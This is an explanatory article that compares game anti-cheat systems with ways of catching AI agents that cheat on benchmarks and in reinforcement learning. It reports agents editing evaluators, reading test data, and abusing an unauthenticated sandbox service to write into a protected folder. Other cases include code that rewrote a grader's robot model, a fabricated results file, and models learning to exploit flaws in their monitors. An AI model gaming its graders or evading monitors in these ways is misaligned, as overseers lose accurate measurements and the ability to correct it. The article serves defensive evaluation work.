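Some organisations already use private tests. CAISI has added private tasks to its copy of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, and Cursor prefers its own CursorBench, which draws on non-public code. But outsiders can't inspect private tests for mistakes, such as a flag left in a configuration file.

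## Integrity checks on the machine where cheating happens

An authoritative server can't fully stop wallhacks or aiming programs, so game companies also run integrity checks on the player's machine. These checks test whether anyone has altered the game's files, its memory or the operating system.

These checks run on a computer the player controls, so a cheat can try to avoid them or feed them false information. Over about twenty years, cheat and anti-cheat developers have both moved their software to lower levels of the system, each side trying to run below the other.

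### From file hashes to kernel drivers

The simplest check compares a hash, or fingerprint, of each game file with a list of valid hashes. Easy Anti-Cheat, which protects *Fortnite* and *Apex Legends*, downloads a signed list, so a cheater can't just edit it. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) reports that a player whose files don't match can only play offline.

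A file check misses changes to the copy of the game running in memory. Phillip Koskinas, who runs anti-cheat at Riot Games, recalls in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that a cheater could once alter a running client and the server would pass the change on to every other player. Authoritative servers ended most of that, but cheats that only read the client's memory still worked.

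Anti-cheat software therefore began to scan memory and look for the cheats themselves. BattlEye, which protects *Rainbow Six Siege*, searches memory for code patterns from known cheats and compares the running programs with a blocklist. It also looks for network connections to cheat sellers, because many cheats have to contact the seller to confirm that the customer has paid.

A list of known cheats is of little use against a new one. Koskinas reports that AI coding agents have made cheats easier to write and that some cheats now have a single user. Riot therefore concentrates on the ways cheats get into the kernel, which change less often than the cheats themselves.

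An ordinary program has to request information about what is in memory from the kernel. A cheat running in the kernel can intercept the request and return a result that hides the cheat, and an anti-cheat program outside the kernel cannot detect this. Game companies responded with anti-cheat drivers. A driver is a program that runs in the kernel, usually to operate a device such as a keyboard or graphics card.

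Windows normally accepts only drivers with a trusted signature, but some cheats get into the kernel by exploiting faults in legitimate drivers from hardware makers. Kernel-level anti-cheat keeps a list of the faulty drivers and either blocks them or refuses to start the game. Koskinas writes that cheaters have hundreds of these drivers to choose from, and that Microsoft can't block many of them without disabling devices that people still use.

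*Watching the Watchers*, a talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia at the Black Hat security conference, describes two further defences. One system gives each player a slightly different build of the game and keeps changing it, so a cheat that relies on where a value sits in memory works on only one build. Riot's anti-cheat, Vanguard, keeps important values in a hidden area of memory that only approved parts of the game can access.

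Riot's figures suggest that its driver has pushed cheaters away from the older methods. Cheats that load into the game account for less than about 10% of the ranked matches in which Riot found a cheater. Koskinas says that about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across *Valorant* and *League of Legends* include a cheater. Riot can count only the cheaters it detects, so the true share is probably higher.

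### Starting before the cheat

An anti-cheat driver that starts with the game may start too late. A cheat can load first, make its changes and remove the faulty driver it used to get in, leaving little for the anti-cheat to find.

Vanguard avoids this by starting its driver when the computer boots. If a driver on Riot's blocklist loads, Vanguard shuts down and the game won't run until the player restarts the machine. So if Vanguard is still running when the player opens the game, no blocklisted driver has loaded since startup. The drawback is that Vanguard's driver runs all day, even when nobody is playing. The kernel anti-cheat in *Genshin Impact*, *Doom Eternal* and the *Call of Duty* games runs only while the game does, according to PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off*.

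Cheats then moved outside the part of the system that Vanguard watches. Some alter Windows as it loads, before any driver starts. Others use an add-on card that reads the computer's memory directly and sends it to a second PC. Programs called pixelbots read only the screen and respond with mouse movements or clicks, sometimes sent through a separate device.

### A signed record of what loaded

Attestation lets a remote service check what happened on a computer without having watched it. A chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps a record that ordinary software can't rewrite, and the service inspects that record. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* describes the basic form, in which the computer sends protected measurements of its start-up to a cloud service, which checks whether security features were on.

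Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender System Guard runtime attestation* (2018) proposed extending such checks to a running computer and named anti-cheat as one use. Windows checks values in the kernel's memory to decide whether a program is protected, so an attacker in the kernel can turn off the protection by changing those values. According to the post, moving this decision to "a separate domain of trust" makes an attack more complex.

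The record works as a chain of hashes. Each time a driver loads, the chip combines its current value with the driver's fingerprint and hashes the result:

new value = hash(old value, driver's fingerprint)

Suppose drivers A, B and C load in that order, and a cheat exploits a flaw in B. The cheat can then unload B and delete it from the list of drivers, leaving only A and C. But the chip's value still depends on all three. When a checker recalculates the chain from the shortened list, it gets a different value, which shows that the list is wrong. The cheat can't change the chip's value to match the shortened list, because software can only add to the chain.

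Microsoft's *GetRuntimeAttestationReport* reference page describes how an anti-cheat program requests a signed report listing the drivers that have loaded. The report comes from the Secure Kernel, a part of Windows that runs separately from the ordinary kernel. The request can include a 32-byte number that the program uses only once. A cheater then can't reuse an old, clean report, because it would contain the wrong number.

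On 24 June 2026, Riot used this feature to let some players run Vanguard only while they play. Vanguard no longer has to be running when a faulty driver loads in order to detect it. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode that stops anti-cheat loading at boot* says the driver report is new in Windows 11 version 25H2 and that Microsoft's Xbox security team worked on it with Riot.

The on-demand mode is optional and requires several other protections on the PC. One checks the signature of the software that starts Windows, another limits which parts of memory an add-on card can read, and a third checks code before the kernel runs it. About 34% of Riot's players already had all of them switched on, and Koskinas reports that the share is growing by one or two percentage points a month. Only about 3% have hardware that can't support them. Most of the rest would have to change settings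 in the computer's firmware, the built-in software that runs before Windows.

Microsoft has also reduced the supply of old drivers. *The Windows Driver Policy* requires new drivers to go through Microsoft's hardware compatibility programme. Since the April 2026 update, by default, Windows no longer trusts drivers from an older signing programme that has expired. Before the change takes effect on a PC, Windows 11 monitors the PC's driver use for at least 100 hours and three restarts, which Microsoft says is to avoid blocking drivers that the machine depends on. Newer drivers with valid signatures can still have faults.

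Attestation keeps the record where the cheat can't alter it, and a server can make the decision. The server still depends on the hardware to report correctly. In *Riot Vanguard patches critical motherboard security flaw exploited by cheaters*, Zahk describes motherboards that reported to the operating system that a protection was active when it had failed to start properly. A correct list of drivers also does not reveal a pixelbot on a separate device.

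### The market for cheats

The price of cheats roughly indicates how well these defences work. Besides counting customers, Collins and colleagues estimated the revenue of the 80 cheat-selling sites in their 2024 study. They multiplied each site's monthly visits by its average monthly price and by the share of visitors who buy something, which is usually between 0.7% and 4% for online shops. A site with 153,000 visits and an average price of $71 would make roughly $76,000 to $435,000 a month. Their estimate for all 80 sites was $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

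The range is wide because nobody knows what share of visitors to a cheat site buy. The researchers could check their method against one court case, in which payment records showed that a site sold 5,848 cheats for *Destiny 2* in 19 months. Their method gave at most 3,699, so it may underestimate sales. The total also leaves out Chinese and Korean sites, private sales on forums and free cheats.

Legal action has not closed this market. South Korea and China have laws against cheat software, but cheating in games is legal in most countries, so game companies usually sue for copyright infringement. Bungie won $6.7 million from one seller of *Destiny 2* cheats but lost an early ruling in its case against another. All the sites it had sued were still selling cheats at the time of the study.

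To measure the defences, the researchers wrote 14 tests, such as changing a game file, inserting code into the running game or loading a driver improperly. They ran the tests on all 11 games and ranked the anti-cheat systems by how many tests they stopped and how severely they responded. For 37 days, they also recorded whether nine sites listed their cheats as working.

| Game, strongest anti-cheat first | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average share of time cheats worked |
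| --- | --- | --- |
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from start-up | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 69.8% |
| *Battlefield 2042* | Kernel | 87.7% |
| *Rainbow Six Siege* | Kernel | 83.3% |
| *The Finals* | Kernel | 83.4% |
| *Overwatch 2* | Ordinary program | 73.8% |
| *Apex Legends* | Kernel | 77.2% |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 72.4% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* (tied) | Ordinary program | 86.2% |
| *Team Fortress 2* (tied) | Ordinary program | 100% (one cheat) |
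| *Battlefield 1* | Mainly the server | 98.0% |

The average price of a cheat correlated strongly with the strength of the anti-cheat (0.948, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but hardly at all with the number of players (−0.101). Cheats also tended to have less working time against stronger anti-cheat (−0.765).

Eleven games are too few to prove that stronger defences raise cheat prices, but the explanation is plausible because a cheat that must defeat a better system costs more to develop and maintain. For example, when *The Finals* updated its anti-cheat policy, five cheats went offline for two days to a week.

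The middle of the table is less consistent. *Battlefield 2042* ranked third, but its cheats worked more of the time than those for *Counter-Strike 2*. *Overwatch 2* outranked two games with kernel drivers, partly because it bans players for minor offences and requires a new phone number for each account. *Warzone*'s kernel driver detected none of the kernel-level tests. The ranking also leaves out server-side detection, where some of these games may be strongest.

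Even *Valorant*, the best protected game, had at least one cheat that its seller listed as working on every day of the study. *Rainbow Six Siege* was the only game that did not. A customer willing to pay and shop around could therefore nearly always cheat.

Bans also raise the cost of cheating. Most anti-cheat systems can identify a player's hardware as well as the account, so a banned player can't return just by opening a new account. Bans make testing more expensive for cheat developers too. Koskinas notes that Riot can ban a TPM by its permanent key. For suspicious accounts, Riot accepts only a TPM built into the processor, because a cheater could replace a separate chip for about $5.

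### Privacy and stability

A rootkit is malicious software that hides deep in a computer and gives an attacker control over it. Dorner and Klausner compared four kernel-level anti-cheat systems with rootkits on seven properties. They gave one point for each property and called a system rootkit-like if it scored four or more.

| Property | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
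| Evades other software or analysis | | | Yes | Yes |
| Disguises its own code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starts with the operating system | | | Yes | Yes |
| Allows remote access | Yes | | | |
| Sends out information about the computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | | | | |
| Is hard to remove | | | Yes | |
| Score | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

For comparison, Flame, a rootkit that the security company Kaspersky found in the Middle East in 2012, also scored 5.

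The scores measure resemblance, not harm. All four systems disguise their code and send out information, so each starts with two points. The threshold of four is a matter of judgement. Much of the evidence came from cheat developers and independent researchers who had taken the software apart, because the companies publish little about how it works. On a PC that uses the on-demand mode, Vanguard no longer starts with Windows, which would lower its score to three.

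The loss of privacy falls mainly on honest players. Easy Anti-Cheat sends players' hardware identifiers and driver records to its servers even when there is no sign of cheating. If that data leaked, someone could use it to track or impersonate players. Alangari and Alharbi summarise a legal analysis in which Greidanus argues that, under EU privacy law, a game generally needs informed consent to scan anything beyond its own process. Most of the privacy policies Greidanus examined mention anti-cheat only vaguely.

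Kernel drivers also put the whole computer at risk. If an ordinary program crashes, other programs keep running, but an error in a kernel driver can crash Windows. Vanguard's developers can disable or uninstall it remotely if they discover a serious flaw, and Dorner and Klausner warn that an attacker who hijacked this feature could gain access to the kernel.

Some anti-cheat systems weaken other protections. At the time of the study, FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches, told players to turn off Windows' memory integrity feature so that it could monitor the system better. Collins and colleagues found that Vanguard suppresses part of the Windows protection that detects kernel changes, because Vanguard's own trap for unauthorised code makes such a change. The on-demand mode instead requires players to turn on more of Windows' own protections.

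### Locks in the agent's workspace

Operators of agent environments can also put checks on the untrusted side, such as making the grading files read-only, running the agent under a restricted account, or blocking its access to the test data. They own the computer, so these checks don't raise the privacy problems of an anti-cheat driver on a player's PC.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two such locks on machine learning tasks in which agents had to improve models that predict credit risk, classify small images, or judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. An agent proposed changes to files in a workspace that held the training program, the evaluation program and the data. It could cheat by changing the evaluation program to report a better score, or by using the test data during training.

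The first lock protects the score and the second blocks access to the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen ran a scripted attack that tried both kinds of cheating in four settings.

| Setting | Changed the score | Used the test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No locks | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator lock only | 0% | 100% |
| Test-data lock only | 100% | 0% |
| Both locks | 0% | 0% |

Each figure covers 120 runs with each of two language models. Since the attack was a script, repeating the runs adds little. The results show that each lock stops the attack it was designed for and has no effect on the other attack.

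The two locks work differently. The evaluator lock records changes to the evaluation program but doesn't prevent them. It takes the score from a clean copy kept on the trusted side, outside the workspace, so the agent's edits to its own copy don't affect the result.

The test-data lock is an integrity check that runs on the untrusted side. It monitors each file the training program opens and blocks access to the test data. The lock runs in the same process as the training program, which the agent can edit, so a more capable agent might find a way around it. Atinafu and Cohen exclude attacks on the operating system from their study and don't present the locks as a complete sandbox.

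They also ran agents that were told to improve the score but were not told to cheat. These agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the runs, but never tried to read the test data. The evaluator lock reduced the share of runs that ended with a compromised score from half to zero.

The figure of one half was the same for both language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, and the researchers had run each with two agent designs in equal numbers. The figure could therefore come from one design that always changed the evaluation and another that never did. They counted any edit to the evaluation program as an attempt, whatever the reason for it. TinyLlama is a very small model, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to that of current agents.

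The evaluator lock made the median run about 25% to 31% longer. For a control agent that changed nothing, both locks together added only about 2%. The researchers attribute the difference to active agents running more evaluations, each of which needs a trusted calculation.

### Six measures compared

Zheng and colleagues compared six defences using 419 cheating attempts on 178 tasks, and found little benefit in one of them, blocking the internet. They counted a task as protected on one of BenchShield's dimensions only if the defence would have stopped every attempt involving that dimension.

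| Defence, used alone | Exposed tasks it would have protected |
| --- | --- |
| Grading in a separate environment | 82–95% on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Nearly as many as a separate environment on observation |
| Running the agent as an unprivileged user | About half on observation and authority |
| Making task files read-only | About a third on authority |
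| Restricting system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| Blocking the network | 2% |

Observation concerns what the agent can see, and authority concerns what it can change. The percentages are shares of the tasks on which agents had exploited that kind of weakness, so they don't apply to benchmark tasks in general.

A separate environment protects the grader much better because the operator doesn't have to find every route to it. Making files read-only stops an agent from editing them directly, but the agent may still be able to replace a tool that the grader uses or make the change through a running service. If the grader's files are on another machine, most of those routes no longer reach them. The game figures fit the same pattern. Checks on the player's machine make cheats more expensive and less reliable, but cheats are still sold. When the server keeps its own record of a player's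 health, editing the client's copy has no effect on that record.

None of the defences helped when the grader counted crashes as passes or had weak tests, because those faults don't depend on where the grader runs. Starting each attempt in a fresh environment and limiting the computer's resources would not have protected any of these tasks either.

Zheng and colleagues also checked the defences against a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of how information and control move through a run. The model predicts that a separate environment stops every leak of protected information, but a few leaks occurred in the real attempts. In some tasks, for example, the agent was supposed to search a mailbox or chat database that contained the protected information, and the model treats such sources as public.

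The percentages come from past runs and may overstate what the weaker defences would achieve, because an agent blocked from using one method can try another. One agent did this in a task based on the strategy game *Civilization VI*. It ran as an unprivileged user and could not write to the folder where the grader would look for its answer. It then found that the service managing the sandbox accepted commands from inside the sandbox without a password, and used the service to put a file in the folder anyway. The grader rejected the file, so the agent scored zero.

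The weakness was in the sandbox software and didn't appear in any of the task's files, so the task's author could not have found it by reviewing them. Every benchmark with the same sandbox configuration had the same weakness.

Agents can also write code that makes the forbidden change later. In another task, an agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program contained code to rewrite the grader's model of the robot so that the parts weighed almost nothing, which would let almost any movement pass. The change would not happen until the grader ran the program, so locking the model only while the agent worked would not have prevented it. Grading in a separate environment would not have been enough either if the program could still write to the grader's files there.

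Access restrictions in the agent's workspace are still useful when the operator can't move the grading out of it, such as when the task is to set up a running server. A restricted account and read-only grading files would leave the agent fewer ways to interfere with the grading.

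## Detecting cheating from records of behaviour

Software on the player's PC can find little trace of a pixelbot, but the server still receives its aim and shots. Operators can therefore look for cheating in the record of play without access to the player's machine.

### Aim, movement and timing

*Identify As A Human Does* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents HAWK, a cheat detector for the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* that copies what experienced human reviewers do. Reviewers watch the match from the suspect's viewpoint, look at statistics such as accuracy and kills through walls, and check whether the player's skills are consistent, since someone who moves like a beginner but aims superbly is suspicious.

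HAWK turns these judgements into measurements, such as how long a player takes to react to an opponent and how much that time varies. Cheaters typically reacted faster and more uniformly than honest players. In one example, cheaters went on guard just before a fight because they knew where the opponent was, while honest players did so at irregular times.

*XGuardian* describes a detector for *Counter-Strike 2* that needs much less data. Its main inputs are the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view. For each kill, the detector takes about 1.5 seconds of play and calculates how fast the aim moved, how sharply it sped up or slowed down, and how much it changed direction. A neural network scores each kill, and a second classifier combines the scores into a verdict on the player for that match. The detector also uses the time of each kill, because some cheaters switch the cheat on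 only after they fall behind. Without the timing data, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.1%.

Neither system is meant to ban anyone by itself. HAWK sends its cases to the game's staff, because an account may hold things the player has paid for. Confirmed cases become training data for the next version. XGuardian marks the suspicious moments so that a reviewer doesn't have to watch hours of replays.

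XGuardian reports a recall of up to 90.7%. This figure is the average of the recall for cheaters and the recall for honest players, weighted by their numbers, so it equals overall accuracy rather than the share of cheaters caught. About 94% of the players were honest, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have scored higher. The published averages imply that, in its best test, XGuardian caught about 100 of 108 cheaters and also flagged about 160 of 1,711 honest players. About six in ten of the flags were therefore wrong, though they are still useful for choosing which replays to watch.

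### How evidence adds up

A single moment of play is weak evidence, but many moments together can be strong. Weatherton (2025), in *Detecting Tool-Assisted Cheating in Competitive Video Gaming Using Machine Learning*, measured the difference in a racing game, which Alangari and Alharbi identify as *Mario Kart Wii*. The model had to distinguish ordinary races from races in which the player had used software tools. Weatherton reports the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures:

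precision = share of flags that are correct

recall = share of cheating that the detector catches

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| What the model judged | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Single frames, using the player's inputs | 0.67 |
| Single frames, using inputs and the state of the game | 0.77 |
| Whole races | 0.91 |
| Whole races, leaving out those by the game's developer | 0.96 |

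The only races the model wrongly flagged were made by the developer, who Weatherton suspected might have used tools. Without those races, every flag was correct and the model caught about 92% of the assisted races. But Weatherton excluded them after seeing the errors, so 0.91 is the safer figure.

Combining many frames makes a detector more accurate. Suppose it finds 60% of a cheater's frames suspicious and 40% of an honest player's. One frame is weak evidence, but over 100 independent frames, the cheater will have about 60 suspicious ones and the honest player about 40. If the operator flags everyone with more than 50, it will miss about 3% of cheaters and wrongly flag about 2% of honest players. Real frames are not independent, because each closely resembles the one before, so a real detector needs more of them.

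Cheating by an agent often leaves an operator less evidence to combine than cheating in a game. An aiming program affects every fight in a match, but an agent may copy an answer in only one or two actions, as o3 did when it found the precomputed results next to its logs. Averaging over the whole run would hide those actions among hundreds of honest ones, so a reviewer has to find the specific actions.

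### When most flags are false

Suppose agents cheated in 100 of an operator's 10,000 runs. A detector that catches 99% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 99 cheating runs and 99 honest ones. Half of its flags would be false, even though it classifies 99% of runs correctly.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common cheating is. Hamin and Edelman reported that CAISI searched its old test records and found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on its version of CVE-Bench. On CVE-Bench, agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw named in the task. The table applies the same imaginary detector to 10,000 runs at each rate.

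| Share of runs with cheating | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 30 | 100 | 77% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 4.8% | 475 | 95 | 17% |

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a reviewer with the same error rates independently examined the 198 flagged runs in the 1% example, about 98 cheating runs and one honest run would still be flagged. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, describes a system of this kind, in which simple rules pick out suspicious runs and an AI judge then reads them. The judge is told that most are false alarms and that it should clear any run without convincing evidence.

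The base rate can also change suddenly when a new model comes out. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs for the data company Scale AI. On SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed cheating on 73% of the tasks compared for Claude Fable 5 but 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions and sets of tasks differed, so these figures don't rank the models precisely. Still, an operator who trusted a detector's flags on Fable 5 would need to check them again on Fable 5.1.

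### Reviewing transcripts with AI

A transcript records an agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Long runs produce too much text for people to read in full, and spot checks can easily miss rare cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from December 2025, recommends that AI models read the transcripts first and people check what the models find.

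CAISI first told its reviewing models to flag too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see a case the models had missed. One simple instruction was to flag every internet search, whatever its purpose. People then examined the flags and refined the instructions. The models gave the number of each suspicious message so that a person could go straight to it.

Several changes made the reviewers more reliable:

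- CAISI told them whether the agent had passed, because they often couldn't work this out from the transcript.
- It gave them the intended solution. Hacking challenges hide their secret text in many odd places, and without the solution the reviewers mistook legitimate discoveries for shortcuts.
- It provided examples of behaviour to flag and behaviour to ignore.
- It combined the scores of several models, and used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

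Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms. The old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up any additional details about the flaw. CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would, so the new rules allow this but still forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks.

Luo and colleagues use a second AI judge to challenge the first judge's verdict on whether a pass was legitimate. If the first judge accepts the pass, the second looks for evidence of cheating, and if the first rejects it, the second checks whether the evidence is sound. Another model settles any disagreement. The second stage changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

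They also separate an unearned pass from a violation. A pass is unearned if the agent didn't solve the task, perhaps because the tests were too weak to detect this. To find a violation, the judge must show how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly or deceptively, and that this affected the grading or was meant to. An operator correcting a benchmark score needs to remove both, but only a violation is evidence that the agent cheated.

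People find these judgements difficult too. Two of the researchers labelled the same 39 runs. They agreed on 34 when deciding whether the pass was earned, and on 31 when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes. The AI judges matched their labels on all 31, but these were probably the easier runs, since the two people had agreed on them.

### EvilGenie's three detectors

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could see and edit a file of tests and the program that ran them. The researchers withheld some of the tests, recorded changes to the test files, and had AI judges read the finished solutions. People then reviewed the runs that any of these methods flagged.

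Held-out tests should catch an agent that has written special cases for the visible ones. Across three commercial coding agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were rough shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Some shortcuts passed both sets of tests. Some agents cheated but still failed the visible tests, and an auditor who examines only passing runs would miss those attempts.

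Monitoring for edited files mostly flagged cleanup. Google's Gemini deleted the test program in several runs, but only after writing a correct solution. In one run it changed the test program, and the researchers counted this as reward hacking even though its solution was correct.

The AI judges did better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known case of cheating. Across all problems, including the nine with faulty or ambiguous tests, it wrongly flagged three solutions and missed two of 12 known cases. It flagged only about 1% of honest solutions, but because few agents had cheated, around a quarter of its flags were wrong. Twelve cases are too few to rank the best judges, and nobody checked every solution that the detectors had passed.

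Contest problems are also easier to judge than long tasks. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's, which had the same 16.7% miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs. A detector with METR's error rates would flag about 50 of those runs, about 35 of them wrongly.

### Records that the operator keeps

A transcript shows what the agent tried to do, but often not whether the attempt affected the score. Zheng and colleagues explain that a transcript may leave out which files the grader received, where the score came from and whether the grader crashed. The agent's messages can also be wrong or misleading, just as a game client's own logs can be.

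The operator's software can record these missing facts outside the agent's control. BenchShield combines such records with the transcript and gives each run one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Checked | The run passed the required checks |
| Vector exposed | The task had a weakness, but there is no evidence that the agent used it |
| Agent violation | The agent used or tried to use a forbidden route |
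| Inconclusive | The evidence is missing or contradictory |

Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 144 runs, made up of 34 reference solutions on safe tasks, 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks and 60 replays of known attacks. It gave a definite verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121 of them, or 96%. Counting the 18 inconclusive runs as failures would reduce this to 84%. It wrongly classed three honest runs as cheating. None of the attacks received the "checked" verdict, though two were classed as only exposure.

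An AI model that saw only the task, the transcript and the score was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and accused 62.5% of the honest ones. This is worse than tossing a coin, so the model was misled as well as short of information. The 36% comes from a separate sample of 40 runs, so the gap between 36% and 96% doesn't measure exactly how much the extra records help. EvilGenie's judges did well with only the problem and the finished code, which suggests that relying on transcripts is a much bigger handicap on some tasks than on others.

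Operators' records don't always show whether an agent cheated. In one task, an agent had to write a program that marked mathematics answers, run a particular AI model on the problems and report its results. The agent built the results file from the correct answers instead of running the model. It made only ordinary changes to its own files, so the access records showed nothing forbidden. An AI auditor found the cheating by comparing the files' contents and edit history with the purpose of the task.

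The rule-based checks take under two minutes and need no AI model. Adding the AI auditors brings the cost of a verdict to about $5 to $10 per run. That may be acceptable for a published benchmark, but it may be too expensive for reinforcement learning, which can involve a very large number of runs.

### Bans, failed runs and penalties

A banned player loses an account and often everything they bought on it, so a false flag can do real harm. A benchmark operator can discard a flagged run or mark it as a failure. CAISI suggests finding and discarding cheating runs by hand when cheating is rare, and building an automatic check into the scoring when it is common. Neither method changes the agent, which may cheat again on the next task.

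In training, the response to a flag changes the model. The operator can lower the reward for a flagged attempt (a penalty) or remove the attempt so that the model doesn't learn from it directly (screening). A missed cheat is more serious than in a game, because the model learns from it.

Experiments published in December 2025 compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model had to solve programming problems, but a loophole let it replace the function that tested its code. Before training, it cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. After training with no defence, it cheated in 79%. With a monitor that always identified cheating correctly, penalties kept the rate close to zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. The rate rose slightly under screening even though the model never learned directly from a successful cheat. Screening had left in attempts where the model tried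 to replace the tests but also wrote a correct solution.

With less accurate monitors, penalties prevented cheating better than screening did but hurt the model's programming ability more. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest attempt, screening discards the attempt, while a penalty teaches the model to avoid honest code. Each setup had only three training runs, and the results varied a lot between them.

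Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used the same loophole with ten runs per setup. They also calculated when cheating pays. Code that runs earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns another 3. Suppose a flag costs 3 points, the monitor is right 90% of the time, and the model honestly solves 35% of the problems. The average rewards are:

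cheating: 0.5 + 3 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25

Honesty earns more reward here, but by the same calculation cheating would earn more if the model could solve fewer than 20% of the problems. This fits another of the paper's findings, that adding easier problems to training can reduce cheating.

Real monitors did worse than this calculation suggests. Wong and colleagues applied penalties using either an AI judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and most runs still ended in cheating. In both sets of experiments, models sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes prevented cheating at least as well as the real ones, even when they were less accurate, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicts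 how well it will work during training.

A probe trained on examples of the loophole itself did much better. This may explain why a probe prevented cheating in all three penalty runs in the earlier experiments, where its training examples also came from the same problems. Wong and colleagues then used what they had learned to improve the monitors for two other tasks, answering medical questions and writing biographies. Some versions of these monitors brought cheating back to its level before training.

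*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that penalties could suppress reward hacking while the model kept improving at the real task. But the method required knowing the true result or whether the model had cheated. An operator who knows this for every attempt may be able to use it in the grader and close the loophole.

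## Repairing graders by repeated attack

No defence in an online game lasts for ever, because when the developer blocks a cheat, its maker soon alters it to work again. Builders of agent environments can try to run this cycle before release, using AI models both to attack the grader and to repair it.

### How quickly cheats return

In 2018, Riot heavily encrypted the *League of Legends* client, which broke the scripts that dodged and attacked for cheaters. The share of ranked games with a cheater fell to 0.0% in the first week. Riot expected cheat makers to need six months to get their most popular scripts working again, but they took about 85 days, Koskinas reported in */dev* under the name mirageofpenguins.

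Cheat makers respond to bans even faster. They usually update their cheats within a few days of a mass ban, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Riot stopped all updates to *Valorant* during its holiday break around the start of 2025, while cheat makers kept working. The share of ranked games with a cheater briefly reached 10% in Brazil. After updates resumed, the worldwide share fell back below 1%. Koskinas, in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, blames the break in updates, though the holidays may also have changed who was playing.

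Riot slows the cycle by hiding what it has detected. If it blocked every cheat immediately, a cheat maker could keep changing the cheat until the block stopped working. Riot therefore delays some bans so that the maker can't easily tell how the cheat was detected. According to Riot Games' */dev* post on Vanguard in *League*, moving detection to the server also helps hide Riot's methods.

An environment builder has an advantage here. The likely attacker is an AI model, so the builder can run a similar model, tell it to cheat and watch every attempt.

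### The hacker–fixer loop

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to automate the repair of graders by repeated attack. The official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted the June version for auditing tasks. In October, Zeng and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the June paper, published a version that separates the grader from the agent before the attacks begin.

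The software runs the task's reference solution in a throwaway container and notes which files change. It uses these to list the files to copy from the agent's container to a fresh grading container. The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder. As with Harbor's separate container, the agent's code may still run beside the tests.

One AI model, the hacker, then tries to pass without doing the task. It can read the grader's source code but can't change it, and it has three attempts in each round. If an attempt passes, an AI judge checks whether it was a hack or an honest solution.

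A second model, the fixer, studies the successful attack and proposes a repair. It may change the grader, the agent's environment or the list of copied files, but not the task's instructions. If the repair passes a set of checks, the hacker attacks the repaired version. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds and can stop early when the hacker finds no more successful attacks.

A task from KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs, shows how the attacks change. The agent had to write a faster program to average a large array of numbers. In one round, the hacker's program gave correct answers while the grader checked them, then returned zeros while the grader timed it. The fixer made the grader check the timed answers too. The hacker's next program calculated the answer once and returned a saved copy, which worked because the grader kept using the same input. The fixer supplied a new input for each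 timed run, and the next three attacks failed.

The loop then stopped, but the task was still vulnerable. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, later passed by moving the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it. An early stop means only that this hacker failed in three attempts.

### Checking that honest solutions still pass

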